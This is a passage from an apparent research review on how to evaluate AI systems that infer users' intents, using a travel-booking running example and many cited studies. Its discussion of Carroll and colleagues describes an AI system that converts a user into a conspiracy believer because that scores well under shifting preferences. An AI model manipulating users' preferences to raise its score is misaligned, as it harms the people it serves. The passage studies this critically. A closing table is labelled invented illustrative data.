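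Suppose it is January and the traveller is planning a summer holiday. Plan A, a packed city tour, is worth 10 points to her today but will be worth only 4 in July. Plan B, a quiet week by a lake, is worth 6 today and will be worth 9 in July.

| Reference intent | Better plan | Regret if the helper books A | Regret if the helper books B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her preferences today | A | 0 | 4 |
| Her preferences in July | B | 5 | 0 |
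| Sum of the two | B | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a person prefers option A in January but no longer prefers it in July. A helper that books A gets a perfect score if the researcher treats her January survey answers as her true intent, but the same booking counts as a mistake if the researcher uses her July answers. Researchers studying changing intent should examine which preference ought to count, but using a single reference intent settles that question before the study starts.

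If the two values are added, the winner depends on how they are weighted. B wins if both months count equally, but A wins if January gets more than five-ninths of the weight. The sum also assumes that a point in January is worth the same as a point in July, which her choices can't establish. A study could collect both sets of preferences and report the regret under each. Readers would then see that the two helpers follow her preferences from different months, and that both may have understood her perfectly.

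The helper may also influence what she wants in July. If it books A and sends her enthusiastic messages about museums all spring, A might be worth 12 points to her by then. Judged by her preferences in July, this helper would score higher than one that booked B and earned 9 points.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. The first one scores −100 because he doesn't want to see it, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores 100. If the system is scored by his preferences at each moment, it does best by converting him whenever it has at least three steps, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If only his final preferences count, one step is enough to make converting him the best choice. Using his initial preferences would protect him, but only if someone measures them before he becomes a believer. If someone measures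 them later, the system will keep him a believer and convert him again if he changes his mind.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count. Each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals allows only actions that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no system. If staying at home is worth nothing to the traveller in either month, both holidays pass this test. Neither holiday is better in both months, so the rule doesn't determine which to choose. If staying at home would be worth 5 in July, only the lake passes.

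Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive standard exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which past or future self they are helping.

### Goals that shift during a conversation

Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, followed students who built a web application over four months with help from a chatbot. Before each conversation, students had to state an intention, such as generating code or fixing a bug. The software didn't let them change it, and they were supposed to start a new conversation if they wanted something else.

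Two of the researchers later read 135 conversations and assigned an intention to every prompt. Only 38.5% of the conversations matched the student's stated intention throughout. About a quarter departed from it in the first prompt, and those that departed typically did so by the second prompt. Conversations about fixing a bug were among the most consistent. 49% of them had at least one mismatch, compared with 75% of conversations about generating code.

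Wittig and colleagues suggest that beginners may struggle to decide in advance what they want from the chatbot, and that a student who receives code may then need to understand it, so her questions change. This is good evidence that one label at the start of a conversation describes the rest of it poorly, but weaker evidence that the students' goals changed. A student who asks for a login page and then asks what one line of it does may have wanted a working login page all along. Mismatches in the first prompt are even less likely to be changes of mind, because the chatbot had not replied yet. The student may have picked the wrong item from the list, or the researchers may have read her prompt differently from how she meant it.

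Long conversations can also make people lose track of their own goals. *OnGoal* (2025) describes users who repeat prompts, ignore their goals or start over. In its study of 20 people, a goal-tracking tool encouraged participants to try new ways of communicating their goals to the chatbot.

Most tests of changing intent use changes that the researchers planned in advance, according to *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026). *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026), which covers database queries, puts one such change into each dialogue. It counts a change as drift only if the user withdraws or replaces an earlier commitment. By this definition, if a traveller asks for a direct flight under $200, dropping the price limit would be drift, but adding a request for an aisle seat would not.

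Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Users Change Their Minds* that language models' average task score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as dialogues contained more information that the user had replaced or withdrawn. Giving the models the correct final request helped, but they still did worse than when they received the whole task in a single message.

These tests work because the final request is fixed. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) builds each conversation backwards from an existing task, so that the original scoring program still applies. This is a sensible way to test whether an assistant can keep up with a user who says she has changed her mind. But the last version of the request is correct by definition, so the test can't show whether the user has really made up her mind or whether the assistant talked her into the change.

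### Why a fixed intent is often reasonable

Inconsistent choices can still express a preference. If the traveller picks flight A over flight B 75% of the time, the standard choice rule with b = 1 gives A an advantage of ln 3, or about 1.1 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading when the traveller's choices vary because she weighs legitimate considerations differently from day to day, such as favouring price one day and sleep the next.

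Inferring a traveller's preference from her choices fails when those choices depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which a site lists flights. If she always takes the flight at the top of the page, and the site lists flight A first 75% of the time, she picks A 75% of the time. If the site listed each of the two flights first half the time, she would pick A 50% of the time. Researchers can't correct for this with a better formula for random error unless they record or vary the order.

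Many everyday goals are also clear before anyone asks. A traveller who has to be at a wedding in Denver on Saturday morning knows her destination before she reads a list of flights. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many comparisons used in RLHF, especially between responses that clearly differ in quality, probably reflect stable preferences. They expect the usual assumptions to work when people understand the question in the same way, already have a view and can express it without the interface distorting it.

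In a single booking, a traveller's destination and arrival time can serve as a fixed reference, while how much she would pay for more legroom may depend on how the site asks. A study could score inferences about the destination and arrival time directly, but ask about the legroom more than once before treating any answer as the truth.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeating items would expose people who answer at random, but not those who consistently misread the question.

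## Asking users to judge what was inferred about them

To test intent inference, researchers can let a system observe people reading their email, working or chatting, have it write statements about what those people want, and ask the same people whether the statements are true. The goals are people's own, so researchers don't have to assign them or ask annotators to guess them. This was also true of the searchers who judged results for their own queries, but they compared two lists of results. Here, people judge a claim about themselves, and reading it can influence their answer.

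### Statements drawn from people's own email

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns observations of someone's computer use into statements about that person, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. If a wedding invitation from a friend appears on the screen, the program might assign a confidence of 1.0 to the statement that the user is invited and 0.4 to the statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. When new evidence arrives, the program looks up related older statements and revises them.

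In the main test, 18 people each gave the program the last 200 emails from their inbox. They then judged 30 statements as accurate or inaccurate, ten from the full program and ten from each of two simpler versions. They also compared the versions' statements directly.

| Version | Judged accurate | Brier score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each email in isolation | 74% | – | 42% |
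| Revises statements but can't search older ones | 73% | 0.36 | 46% |
| Full program | 76% | 0.17 | 62% |

The three versions scored similarly on accuracy, and none of the differences was significant. Shaikh and colleagues had anticipated this, because a program can be accurate by stating the obvious, such as that someone is using a computer. But when participants compared statements directly, they clearly preferred those from the full program.

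The Brier score measures how well the program's confidence in its statements matches participants' judgments of them. It is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the participant calls the statement accurate and 0 otherwise. If the program gives 0.9 confidence to the statement that a traveller wants a low fare and she agrees, the squared gap is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If she disagrees, it is 0.81. Lower scores are better, and a program that always gave 0.5 confidence would score 0.25.

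The version that couldn't search older statements did worse than that, so its confidence was misleading. The full program did much better, but giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18, almost as well. That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knew the 76% in advance. Most of the full program's calibration error came from underconfidence, and participants accepted every statement it gave the highest confidence.

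Five people then let Shaikh and colleagues' program watch their screens for five days. The participants judged 79% of its statements accurate, but its Brier score was 0.28, slightly worse than if it had assigned every statement a probability of 0.5. The error again came from underconfidence. All five participants knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, because few other people would install such a program. They may therefore have judged it generously.

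### From what people do to why they do it

A helper often needs to know why someone did something as well as what they did. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer reasons from at least four days of screen recordings. Their system lists what a person did, groups actions that form a pattern or seem to conflict, and writes an explanation for each group. It then groups the explanations from different days and explains those groups in the same way. If someone switches between three note-taking apps, spends an hour setting up keyboard shortcuts and abandons a half-written outline, the system might conclude that she enjoys setting up productivity tools more than using them.

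Nine people rated these explanations alongside statements that an older program, by Shaikh and colleagues, had produced from their screen activity. For one participant, the older program produced the statement that she was applying for PhD programmes. The new program's explanation was that she acts decisively when helping others but avoids decisions about her own career.

| Average rating, from −3 to 3 | Older program | New system |
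|---|---|---|
| The statement is accurate | 1.72 | 1.30 |
| It reveals something important about who I am | −0.37 | 1.17 |

The new statements were much more revealing, but they may also have been less accurate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that they were not, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but 174 ratings from nine people are too few to support that conclusion. Their test result implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.9 points for the loss of accuracy.

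It can also be unclear what a participant is agreeing to. The system observed one woman only during her spring break, and she said that several statements described her at that moment but didn't fit how she sees herself. She could reasonably have called them accurate or inaccurate, because the question didn't specify a period. An assistant planning her next holiday might even do better with those statements than with ones that fit how she sees herself.

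Another participant read a statement that his time cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and that this was bad for him. He agreed about the tension but not that it was a problem, and a single accuracy rating can't record that partial agreement. Even so, the statement made him wonder whether his life was in disarray.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether knowing someone's motives leads to better help. Twelve other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed for tasks of their own. The agent based half of its proposals on inferred motives and half on facts about the task. For a PhD student preparing a presentation, it used the motives to suggest practising questions her committee might ask, and the facts to suggest an outline. Participants rated the proposals based on motives better at addressing their underlying needs (4.60 out of 7, compared with 3.84), but rated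 both kinds equally useful for the immediate task (4.87).

In these ratings, participants judged only proposals. When the agent attempted a sample of them, it completed 72%, and participants rated the quality of the work slightly below neutral on average. The study shows that people like proposals for help based on their motives, but not that the help leaves them better off.

### Accurate statements that people don't want

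A statement about a person may be clearly true and still be of no use to them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users separate questions about accuracy, usefulness and comfort. The study adapted the program by Shaikh and colleagues to draw inferences from each participant's own chat history. Participants picked six inferences that stood out to them, and the software added six that it classified as especially sensitive. One participant had only eleven inferences, so the total was 215.

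Participants called 166 of the inferences (77%) accurate. This figure isn't comparable to the 76% for email, because it describes a selection of striking and sensitive inferences. Of those 166, participants thought 23 weren't worth the system knowing. One woman agreed with a statement about how she plans things but couldn't see why ChatGPT would need to know it. A participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work didn't think it needed to remember anything about family.

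Fifteen inferences were accurate but made participants uncomfortable, and another 22 were inaccurate and also made them uncomfortable. If Monteiro and colleagues had asked only about accuracy, the 15 would have counted as successes. Ratings of accuracy and usefulness did correlate, at 0.65. Some of that correlation may reflect how much participants liked an inference overall, since the same person answered all the questions about it.

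Participants could also see the messages behind each inference, and they caught mistakes that an outside annotator might have missed. In one case, a participant had pasted a job description into a chat, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. In another, it inferred an interest in acting from a brainstorming session for a course called "acting for business". In both cases the participant knew why the text was in the chat, which is a strong reason to ask the person directly.

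### Why people agree too easily

In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later gave each of them what looked like an individual result. They rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average, although everyone had received the same text. Psychologists call this the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect, in which people accept vague descriptions of themselves that would fit almost anyone.

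*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) looked for a similar effect with AI. The 238 participants played an investment game and then read predictions about how they would invest in future, supposedly from an AI system, astrology and a personality test. The predictions were written in advance and did not depend on how anyone had played. A random half of the participants received flattering predictions, such as that they would invest rationally, and the rest received unflattering ones. The flattered group rated its predictions 36% more valid and 42% more personalised. Because the predictions were about the future, participants had less to check them against than someone who reads a statement about last week's email.

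People can also interpret a vague statement in a way that makes it fit them. On the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, many users who ask the chatbot DeepSeek to tell their fortune call the results highly accurate. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) attributes this largely to the Forer effect and confirmation bias, because users connect general statements to specific events in their lives. Users are also more likely to post about a reading that seemed astonishingly accurate than about a dull or wrong one.

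Some statements that participants approved in the email study look vulnerable to the same effect. For example, the statements that a person values their privacy and knows that investments can lose money would fit a great many people with an email account. One participant said that people should use the program instead of asking for zodiac signs.

Vagueness might explain the good accuracy ratings that users gave the statements about motives. Zhao and colleagues' system looks for behaviour that seems contradictory, so it often writes that someone is one way in some situations and the opposite in others. Forer's text did the same when it told readers that they were sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. Flattery is unlikely to explain the ratings, because many of the system's statements were unflattering, and Lee's results suggest that people are less willing to believe those.

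A harder problem is that people may adopt a motive because the system suggests it. One participant said a statement put into words something they had regularly discussed with their spouse. Those conversations took place before the study, so they support the statement. Another said their view of themselves had been blurry, and that reading the statements was like looking in a mirror and finally understanding. The system may have discovered this second participant's motive or supplied it, and the rating would be the same either way. The choice-blindness experiments, in which people gave reasons for choices they hadn't made, suggest that a sincere explanation afterwards can't settle which happened.

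The risk probably grows as people forget what they originally wanted. In *Intent Lenses*, Ram, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) built a system that infers from photos of conference slides why someone took them, and writes notes to match. Eight of nine academics said it had correctly inferred their intent. But they had taken the photos several months earlier, and nobody had recorded their reasons at the time. In earlier interviews with four other researchers, Ram and colleagues had found that people struggle to recall why they took a photo. Someone who has forgotten their reason can judge only whether the suggested one is plausible.

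On average, participants deleted about 10% of the notes the system generated and edited 19%, and one person deleted 39%. These changes give some further evidence, but they reflect what people wanted from the notes during the study, which may differ from what they wanted when they took the photos.

### Mixing in decoys

Researchers can measure the Forer effect by mixing in decoys, statements drawn from another person's data, without telling participants which are which. Suppose the traveller accepts 76% of the statements that a system drew from her email. If she also accepts 60% of the statements it drew from a stranger's email, the system's access to her inbox raised her acceptance rate by only 16 percentage points, compared with 56 if she accepts 20% of the stranger's.

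A user who accepts a decoy, a statement written about a stranger, isn't necessarily gullible, because the statement may be true of her too. But her acceptance shows that the system can write a statement she accepts without using her data. If she is a PhD student, statements about another PhD student will fit her better than statements about a retired plumber, so they test more strictly whether the system has learned anything about her beyond her occupation.

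Some statements don't work as decoys, because the traveller will immediately spot one that names the stranger's employer or roommate. The stranger also has to agree to let other people read the statements, which could be a lot to ask when they concern anxiety or an unhappy job.

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) ran a test of this kind, but with decoys written by a model instead of drawn from another person. For about a month, 20 people chatted with an AI companion about their daily lives. A language model then predicted how each participant would answer five questions, including one about what responsibility the wealthy have to society and three the participant had written. Participants saw four unlabelled answers to each question and rated how much each sounded like them. Yun and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0% to 100%.

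| Basis for the answers | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 77% |
| The participant's answers to a survey about values | 73% |
| A random persona | 51% |
| A persona designed to be the participant's opposite | 35% |

The random persona scored almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so participants weren't just accepting whatever they read. This makes the 77% stronger evidence. The answers based on chats also imitated each participant's writing style, so participants may have recognised their style as well as their values. But style can't explain most of the result, because the answers based only on the survey scored nearly as high.

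The decoys were fairly easy to reject, since an answer designed to be someone's opposite may sound wrong immediately. However, one participant rated both the matching and opposite personas highly because each fitted a different side of their outlook. An answer based on another participant's chats would have been as specific as the real one, and so probably harder to reject.

### Recording the intent before showing the inference

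If the traveller writes down why she chose a flight before she sees the system's explanation, the explanation can't influence what she writes. Participants in the study by Yun and colleagues similarly completed a 57-question survey about their values before they saw the AI's account of them. They later compared two unlabelled charts, one based on their survey answers and the other on the AI's guesses at those answers, and 15 of the 20 preferred the survey chart. Yet 13 of the 20 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues caution that a persuasive explanation can sway people's judgments, and they treat the participants' opinions as evidence of how the AI came across.

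The survey covered broad values, such as tradition and achievement, but a person's reason for a single action is harder to record. If a researcher interrupts the traveller after every click to ask what she wants, the questions may change how she searches or lead her to invent a reason when she had none.

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a method that avoids the interruptions. They studied empathic accuracy, or how well one person can tell what another is thinking or feeling. In a typical study, they film two people talking. Each person watches the recording alone, stops it wherever she remembers having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Someone else watches the same recording, which stops at the same moments, and guesses what that person wrote. Independent judges give each guess 0 points if it differs from the written report, 1 if it is similar and 2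 if it is essentially the same.

A researcher could adapt this method to the booking site by replaying the traveller's screen to her a few minutes after she books. Suppose she reports ten thoughts, such as "that one leaves too early", and a model watching the recording earns 12 of the 20 possible points for guessing them. The researcher could then shuffle the model's guesses among the ten moments and have judges score them again. If the shuffled guesses earn 5 points, the model earned about 5 of its 12 points by guessing thoughts that travellers have all the time. Shuffling serves the same purpose as decoys without requiring anyone else to share private data.

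The user is never asked to approve a guess, so she can't adopt one as her own. But she may still misremember, leave out something embarrassing, or think of a reason for the first time while watching herself. The method also can't confirm a motive she was unaware of. If the model writes that she compares fares to put off deciding whether to go at all, and her notes don't mention this, the judges will mark the guess wrong even if it is right.

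Researchers could also ask for the same ratings again some days later. The woman observed during spring break might reject statements in April that she had accepted in March, which would show that the statements described a passing state. However, repeating the question only tests reliability, because someone who has come to believe a suggested motive may rate it highly both times.

These safeguards are uncommon in this research. Shaikh and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, Monteiro and colleagues, and Ram and colleagues don't describe using decoy statements drawn from other people, recording intents in advance or repeating the ratings days later. Yun and colleagues used decoys and an earlier survey but didn't repeat the ratings. The reported accuracy of about 76% to 79% may be close to the truth, but without decoys we can't tell how much of it came from people's own data.

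### Predicting answers instead of seeking approval

A system can also show that it understands someone by predicting her answers to questions it hasn't seen. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a method called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A language model interviews a person about her preferences, such as which articles she likes to read, using open questions or made-up borderline cases. She also judges a set of new cases held out from the interview, and the model has to predict those judgments from what she said.

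The scoring resembles that of Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game, which tested estimates on new sets of flights, but here people answer according to their own tastes rather than weights a researcher gave them. A vague statement that a user "values quality but also likes variety" improves the score only if it helps predict which articles she picks. Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that the interviews often led to better predictions than instructions people wrote themselves or examples they labelled.

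Participants also reported that the interviews raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This is useful for someone who wants good recommendations, but it complicates the test. If the model asks the traveller whether she minds flying over a holiday weekend, and she judges the new cases afterwards, she may give weight to something she would otherwise have ignored. The model would then be predicting a preference its own question helped to create. A researcher could check for this by having some participants judge the cases before the interview and others after it. Another problem is that saying she would read an article doesn't commit her to reading it, so even a perfect prediction of her answers wouldn't show whether she would actually read it.

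## Checking inferences against later behaviour and outcomes

Researchers can test an inference against a person's later actions without asking her to approve it. If a booking site infers that a traveller cares most about sleeping late, it should be able to predict which flight she books next month. Researchers can also check whether acting on the inference helps, by comparing people who get help based on it with people who get help without it. Both tests work for goals that people had before the study. Google's live traffic also worked for such goals, and it agreed better with query owners than with outside judges.

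### Predicting the rest of the record

In held-out prediction, researchers hide part of the record of a person's behaviour, infer a reward function from the rest, and test how well it predicts the hidden part. Route choice suits this method well because GPS records show which roads people took.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collected 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of sharp left turns, and searched for the cost that drivers attached to each. Their human model applies the standard choice rule to whole routes:

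P(route) = exp(−cost of route) / sum of exp(−cost) over all routes considered

In the model, two routes with the same cost are equally likely, and a route whose cost is one unit higher is about 37% as likely. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the costs to a fifth of the trips, then used the model to predict the route of each of 7,403 other trips from its start and end points.

The model received the driver's destination, which is the clearest part of what she wants, so this test covers only her preferences among roads. The same researchers explain in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008) that they tested prediction because the quality of a recommended route is hard to assess. They also asked 21 students which route they would take between two familiar places in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. At most eight students chose the same route in any situation, and 15 students changed routes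 depending on the situation. A single set of preferences for all drivers can't capture such differences.

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to roads worldwide. They tested their model on trips from dates outside the training data and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route.

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model can predict what people do next on their phones. The researchers collected four weeks of screenshots from 20 people's ordinary phone use, and a model turned these into about 360,000 written actions. For each person, they trained a predictor called LongNAP on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. LongNAP takes 16 actions as input and predicts the next eight, and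 a language model rates the similarity between the predicted and real actions from 0 to 1.

| What the model predicted | Measure | Simpler method | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi routes | Distance shared with the real route | 72.4% (fastest route) | 78.8% |
| Taxi routes | Trips at least 90% matched | 43.1% (fastest route) | 53.0% |
| Google Maps driving routes | Whole route correct | 42.8% (travel time plus hand-set penalties) | 49.6% |
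| Phone actions | Similarity, 0 to 1 | 0.27 (Gemini, given similar past actions) | 0.38 |

The learned model did better in every case, so the records contained information about people's preferences or habits that the simpler methods missed. Phone actions were still hard to predict. Only 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions scored 0.5 or more, which roughly means the main actions were right but some details or the order were wrong. The figure rose to 25.9% where LongNAP was most confident.

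The language model that scored LongNAP had also provided its training reward, so LongNAP may partly have learned to make predictions that this model scores highly. This can't explain the whole improvement, because two of the researchers compared predictions themselves and preferred LongNAP's 79% of the time.

### Why good prediction isn't proof of intent

One version of the Google Maps model had a separate reward for every stretch of road. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for it. That reward improves the predictions by compensating for the mistake in the map, but it doesn't mean that drivers like the road for its own sake. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rewards their model learns won't reflect people's real preferences.

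All of the trips also came from people who had navigation switched on. Many of these drivers were presumably following a route Google Maps suggested, so a model could predict some of their choices by learning which routes the app tends to suggest.

Habits are easy to predict whether or not the person likes them. One of the two highest LongNAP scores, 0.46, was for someone who used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. The best simpler method scored 0.42 for this person, compared with 0.22 to 0.29 for 18 of the other 19 people. The high score shows that the person had a routine, but not that the model had correctly inferred why they filled in surveys or whether they would rather have stopped. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues warn that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want an assistant that helps them procrastinate.

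Temptations cause a similar problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, even though she was hoping someone would take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

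They turn this into a model of someone scrolling through a feed. After each item, there is a chance q that she still wants another. There is also a chance p that the item draws her into the next one, whether she wants it or not. Each item she wants is worth v to her, items after she has had enough are worth nothing, and the time each item takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. If she visits the site, these rules imply:

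average items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit per visit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula comes from items she wants, and the second from items she sees after she has had enough. Here are four feeds with v = 2:

| Feed | p | q | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
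| More worthwhile | 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 | 7 |
| Extremely tempting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | −4 |

The site records visits growing from six items to nine with both the more tempting feed and the more worthwhile one, but the user is worse off with the first and better off with the second. With the extremely tempting feed, she would be better off staying away, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume that she realises this. Her use of the site therefore rises as the feed gets more tempting, then suddenly stops.

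The problem arises even if the site is run only for her welfare, because it measures the wrong thing. Kleinberg and colleagues treat what she wants on reflection as her real preference and the impulse as an obstacle. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and no amount of scrolling data could confirm it.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

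For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested for this gap among 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They collected two sets of tweets for each user. One set was the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, chosen largely by predicting what the user would click on, reply to or linger over. The other was the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

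Overall, Twitter users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the chronological selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selection also contained more hostility towards political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. A researcher who used time spent as the reference intent would therefore conclude that the algorithm serves people better, and would miss that they say they like its political tweets less than the chronological ones.

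The effects are small, and what people say isn't a perfect reference either. Someone may tell a researcher that she doesn't want angry tweets because that answer sounds better. Milli and colleagues also built each person a third feed from the ten tweets they said they wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan, though almost all of the drop in partisanship came from having fewer tweets from the other political side. This feed was bound to score well on stated wants because it was built from them. Nobody used it for a few weeks and reported whether it was an improvement.

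Some kinds of behaviour may reflect what people want better than others do. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values 715 American users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values a model detected in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values X's algorithm promoted correlated at −0.15 with people's own.

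Likes and reposts also correlated with people's stated values (0.22 to 0.41), but replies hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to posts they object to, and X has given predicted replies up to 27 times the weight of predicted likes. This suggests that researchers who need a behavioural reference should prefer deliberate acts, such as following an account. However, the evidence on replies is limited. It comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of such actions. Broad values also only roughly indicate what someone wants to read.

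### Testing whether the help works

An outcome test measures what happens when a system acts on its inference. People bring their own tasks, and the researcher randomly assigns each person to help that uses the inference or to otherwise identical help that doesn't. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) describes a similar comparison between two versions of a writing assistant. Both offer help unprompted, but only one uses the writer's interactions with the editor to infer what she is doing. But the ten participants wrote short stories on assigned themes, so the study would have to be repeated with people's own writing to show how well the inference serves their own goals.

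A trial on the booking site could use four measures:

| Measure | What the researcher counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | She changes a filter that the helper set | She may not notice a wrong one |
| Undone actions | She cancels the flight within a day | Her plans may have changed |
| Completion | She books a trip | She may have given in to pressure |
| Later regret, in the everyday sense | A week later, she wishes she had booked another flight | A delay may have spoiled the trip |

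Random assignment should make changed plans and delays about equally common in both groups, so they shouldn't bias the comparison. But the helper itself may cause unnoticed errors or pressure, and random assignment doesn't correct for those. A helper that pressures people could raise completion and reduce corrections while serving them worse, so the trial needs several measures.

Comparing outcomes with and without the inference also requires many participants. If 12% of travellers cancel without the inference and 9% cancel with it, the researcher needs about 1,670 bookings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Small studies therefore tend to rely on ratings and on behaviour that researchers can measure continuously.

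Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, ran a field study of this smaller kind. Their assistant asks someone what she intends to do on her computer and a couple of clarifying questions, then compares her screen with her intention every two seconds. If she seems distracted, it sends a gentle reminder. Over three weeks, 22 people used three programs: this assistant, a simple program that reminded them of their intention, and one that only recorded what they did.

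People were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the simple reminder, or about six minutes an hour compared with ten. They also rated their activity as slightly closer to what they had intended (4.44 compared with 4.23). These are good results for people's own goals, but a language model estimated the time off task, and the assistant also uses a language model to decide when to step in. If both mistake a YouTube lecture for a distraction, the assistant will nudge a student away from it, and her estimated time off task will fall even though the lecture was part of her work.

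Participants gave feedback on 161 of the assistant's judgments and marked 31.1% of them as incorrect. This isn't the assistant's overall error rate, since people chose when to give feedback. In an earlier test on recordings of assigned tasks, the assistant was right 87.8% of the time, but Choi and colleagues had created the off-task examples by pairing a recording with the intention from a different one. An obvious mismatch, such as editing a spreadsheet when the intention is to plan a holiday, is easier to judge than whether a student watching YouTube is studying.

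The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of inference, because the assistant differed from the simple reminder in other ways, including its clarifying questions. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (2025) comes closer to isolating it. The system uses a screenshot to infer a goal, such as strengthening a paper's argument, and adds that goal to a language model's instructions. Fourteen people compared help with and without the inferred goal for 70 screenshots of their own work, and preferred the help that used it in 71% to 86% of cases. But they were judging the help itself, and a suggestion can look useful without improving the finished paper.

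Trials should also count unwanted help. In the user study for *ProAgent* (2025), an assistant that responds to a person's surroundings, some rival systems offered information about subway advertisements while participants were busy with their phones, which participants found intrusive. Another useful measure is whether people return to unfinished activities. Users of *ITO* (2026), which groups browser tabs by what someone seems to be doing, said the program made it easier to return to them. Comparing how often people resumed an activity with and without the program would test this.

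### A combined design

These measures can fail in different ways, so a study could apply several to the same inference. Suppose 400 people who are planning a trip each book two flights on a test site, in random order. One flight is for an assigned trip to a cousin's wedding in Denver on Saturday morning, and the other is for the trip they were already planning. They pay only for the flight for their own trip.

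For each trip, the study works like this:

1. Before searching, the traveller writes down what matters most to her about the flight. The system never sees this.
2. The system watches the first half of her search and writes one sentence saying what matters most to her. An annotator watches the same part and does the same.
3. She picks a shortlist of four flights and books one. The researchers check whether it is the one that the system's sentence favours.
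4. A week later, she says whether the sentence is accurate. She also judges an unlabelled decoy about another traveller.

Judges who don't know where a sentence came from decide whether it matches the task text, the annotator's label and the traveller's earlier statement. For a random half of the travellers, the site uses the inference to reorder the flights during the second half of the search. The table covers only the other 200 travellers, because reordering could change what people book.

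**These results are invented.** They show the percentage of inferences that match each reference under different faults. With 200 people, the standard error is at most 3.5 points, and a random guess would match the booked flight 25% of the time.

| Fault | Trip | Task text | Annotator's label | Earlier statement | Rating a week later | Flight booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Own | – | 82 | 80 | 84 | 78 |
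| People misread the task | Assigned | 55 | 81 | 83 | 85 | 79 |
| System understands only assigned goals | Assigned | 87 | 85 | 86 | 88 | 81 |
| | Own | – | 50 | 46 | 49 | 41 |
| System makes the same guesses as annotators | Own | – | 85 | 47 | 50 | 40 |
| People accept anything plausible | Own | – | 48 | 45 | 84 | 39 |
| System has learned a temptation | Own | – | 78 | 43 | 40 | 85 |
| Earlier statement is out of date | Own | – | 79 | 44 | 83 | 80 |

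Many people may have misread the task and thought they could fly on Saturday morning, when they had to be in Denver by then. If so, the system correctly inferred what they were trying to do, and its inferences disagreed only with the task text. A study that used only that text would have scored the system at 55%.

A system that can infer only assigned goals would score an excellent 87% in the same study. The assigned wedding trip has one clear requirement, and people search for flights that meet it. When they plan their own trips, they browse and compare, and the system can't infer what they want.

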